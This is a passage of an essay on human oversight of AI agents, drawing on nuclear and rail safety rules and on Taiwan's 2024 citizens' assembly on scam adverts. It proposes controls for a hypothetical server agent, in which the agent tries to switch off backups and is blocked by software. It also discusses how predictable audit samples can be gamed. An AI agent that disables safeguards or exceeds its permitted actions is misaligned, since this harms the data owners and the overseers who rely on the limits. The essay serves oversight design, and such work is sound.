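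The nuclear rules are more general, with most of the detail in 563 pages of separate guidelines. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an instrument wrongly showed an open valve as closed. Certain applicants for reactor permits must now design their control rooms using up-to-date research on how people work with machines, and set up a programme that covers emergency procedures and operator training. Makers of some medical devices must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively, and the official guidance lists conditions to consider, such as noise and poor light.

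Other American rules limit train crews to twelve hours on duty and set a minimum number of licensed operators for each reactor shift.

The two-person rule for American nuclear weapons protects against one person who is disloyal or unwell. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach. The rule protects much less against a mistaken order, because both officers receive the same order.

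These rules carry over unevenly to an agent that acts in seconds.

| What the rules fix | Use for the server agent |
|---|---|
| Interface | Carries over well. Each deletion request could show the last backup and the data's owner. |
| Training | Carries over partly. Practice on planted errors helps, but goes out of date when the supplier changes the model. |
| Rest and staffing | Helps people who review plans and samples, but even a rested person can't read a command that has already run. |
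| Reporting | Carries over well, because software can log every step, including the near misses. |
| Two people | Suits a few irreversible actions that can wait. |

Railway and nuclear engineers also plan what the machine should do when something goes wrong. Crootof and colleagues recommend a safe failure mode, such as "stop movement", and point out that handing control to a person may be the wrong choice when there is very little time to react. A safe mode for the server agent might let it read data but not change anything.

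A person who takes over from an automated system should keep its safeguards. Crootof and colleagues describe the captain of the USS *John McCain*, who distrusted his ship's glitchy navigation system and often used its backup manual mode, which disabled built-in safeguards and so helped make the ship's later accident possible. An engineer who takes over from an AI agent should therefore be unable to delete a database that has no backup.

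Crootof and colleagues present the three sets of rules as successes but don't measure how many accidents each requirement prevented. They also warn that such heavy regulation may not be worthwhile where no lives are at risk, which is true of most server work.

### Taiwan's assembly

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, said in an interview with the AI Now Institute that people should stop putting humans in the loop of AI and instead "put AI into the loop of humanity". She means that people should use AI to help them listen to one another and decide things together, rather than serve as part of an AI system. Her main example is a citizens' assembly in 2024, when scammers were flooding Taiwan's internet with adverts that used faked videos of trusted public figures.

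The assembly met online on 23 March 2024 and covered more than scam adverts. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four questions about platforms and false information, including whether to strengthen self-regulation or government supervision. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published the official results in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers, received 1,760 valid responses, and selected people to match the population by gender, age and region. They also recruited people who worked in digital industries.

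The 447 participants were split into 44 groups of about ten. They received a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, discussed it, and questioned a panel of eight experts. Tang says that AI transcribed and summarised the discussions but made no decisions. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) records that 436 people completed surveys both before and after.

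Tang reports that 85% endorsed the core recommendations and that the rest could live with them. The ministry's results show similar support for individual proposals, though they don't include a vote on a package. After the discussion, 85.5% supported substantial fines for platforms that harm information integrity by misusing AI, and 83.5% wanted the government to be able to suspend offending AI systems. Support had been higher before the discussion, by 4.4 and 6.9 percentage points respectively, so the discussion didn't create it.

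It did change some opinions. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from about 83% to 56%. But 85.3% thought platforms should bear primary responsibility, and 86.2% thought the government should. At least 71% must therefore have agreed with both, which gives a legislator little guidance on choosing between self-regulation and government supervision. The participants were also unusually well educated, as about 88% had at least a college degree.

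The government proposed an anti-fraud law that spring, and the legislature passed it in July. The law requires large platforms to verify their advertisers, publish transparency reports and act on fraudulent adverts within 24 hours of an official notice, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs scans platforms for scam adverts, and its *United Against Fraud* (2026) reports that the number impersonating someone fell from a peak of 38,139 a week in 2024 to about 670 a week in June 2026. Adverts for suspicious investments fell from 77,484 to about 388. Comparing an average with the worst week exaggerates the fall, but hardly enough to account for it.

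Tang says the fall happened because "we gave people a voice", not because of a smarter filter. The evidence points more strongly to the law and how officials enforced it. A Reuters investigation, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), describes that enforcement using internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Taiwan ordered platforms to verify financial advertisers in 2023, before the assembly. When Meta's response didn't satisfy regulators, they extended the requirement to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

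Meta's tests found that verification immediately reduced scam adverts by up to 29% in the countries that required it, including Singapore, where an assembly in Taiwan can't explain the fall. Verification alone doesn't account for Taiwan's fall of more than 90%, but Taiwan did several other things at the same time. The government built an AI scanner and a website where the public has reported more than a million suspicious items. Platforms also train their detection software on fraud patterns the government reports to them, according to the government's *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*.

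The assembly may have helped the law pass quickly or made heavy fines easier to defend, but nobody can say how the law would have fared without it. Soon afterwards, Tang said in *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, that the assembly's members broadly favoured digital signatures for adverts and more oversight of platforms.

Taiwan probably did benefit, since monthly fraud losses were 57% lower in November 2025 than in August 2024, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange. But some of the harm moved elsewhere. Meta's software showed the blocked adverts more often to users in other countries. Within Taiwan, a survey by GASA (2026), an anti-scam alliance, found that people were encountering more scams through email, social media and messaging apps than a year earlier.

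The assembly's members helped set a rule, and platforms, software and officials applied it to individual adverts. In the terms used earlier, the public was over the loop. Tang compares the members to jurors, but jurors decide a particular case, and these members never decided whether a particular advert could run. An assembly can therefore help keep power in human hands and settle what a system should aim for, but it can't catch an error.

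### The server agent under a combined design

These designs complement each other fairly well, because each covers something the others leave out. No one has tested them together, but the server agent shows how the combination might work.

A small committee would set the agent's limits before it ran. It would include an engineer, a lawyer, the infrastructure manager and someone from finance, who could point out that some data is needed only for the yearly tax return. The committee might decide that the agent may read data and restart servers, but may not switch off backups or destroy data by any method, including emptying tables. The most it could do with an unused database is move it to an archive where nobody can erase it for 400 days, which is long enough for people who use it once a year to notice that it has moved. A company can decide how long to store its own files without consulting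 the public, but if the agent decided which members of the public received a benefit, people outside the organisation should help set the limits.

That night, the agent marks the database as unused at step 95. At step 140, it tries to stop the backups, and the software blocks it. At step 212, it asks to archive the database. The request goes to the finance team with the date of the last login, which comes directly from the server's records and not from the agent. If nobody answers, the database stays where it is. The finance team's check has everything that *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists as necessary for this kind of oversight: a limit on the agent's authority, a checkpoint that matches the risk, an independent basis for judgement, and the power to stop the action.

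The engineer would review the agent's plan for the night instead of its commands. Since a sensible plan can still lead to a harmful step, the software would enforce the committee's limits on each command.

A reviewer from outside the server team would check a sample of the agent's actions. The agent takes 212 actions a night, or 1,484 a week. If she reads 50 random actions a week, she has about a 3% chance of seeing any particular one, so sampling is a poor defence against a single disastrous deletion. It works better for repeated faults. If the agent made the same mistake once a night, she would have a 21% chance of seeing it in the first week and a 91% chance within ten weeks. She should also plant some errors to test the finance team and the engineer.

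Neither the agent nor the server team should be able to predict the reviewer's sample. Reuters found that when Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public advert library for scams, Meta's staff identified the most popular search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the suspicious adverts they found. This removed some real scams but also made the results look cleaner than they otherwise would have. The company should replace the reviewer every few years, as Laux recommends for auditors, and she should report to the board, not the infrastructure manager.

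The engineer, the reviewer or anyone on the finance team could halt the agent alone, without asking a manager. Restarting it would take two people, at least one of them from outside the server team. Requiring a second person only for restarts adapts the two-person rule so that one careless person can't set the agent going again. If the agent tried to change its own permissions or archived more than ten databases in a night, the software would also put it into read-only mode. The company's servers must be able to run without the agent so that halting it is safe.

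*When Agents Act Unwatched* distinguishes stopping an action from holding an organisation accountable for it. Accountability requires a record of who authorised the action, someone with the right to question it, and a way to repair the damage. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for dividing duties between providers and users in a way that left nobody responsible for the human and the machine together. *When Agents Act Unwatched* would instead make the executive who chose to deploy the agent responsible for the whole arrangement, and the supplier responsible for defects in the software.

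The design costs more than an approval gate. The company has to pay for the committee and the reviewer, and it saves less because it keeps unused data for another 400 days. For a small company with little to lose, good backups and a ban on deletions might be enough.

People will still make mistakes. Suppose a new clerk in finance tells the agent that nobody needs the database. When the tax return is due, the team finds the database missing, restores it from the archive and loses an afternoon. The log shows that the clerk approved the request, and the executive has to explain to the board why someone so new was speaking for the team. If the committee had chosen to keep archives for 180 days instead of 400, the data might have been gone by then, and the committee would have to answer for that choice.
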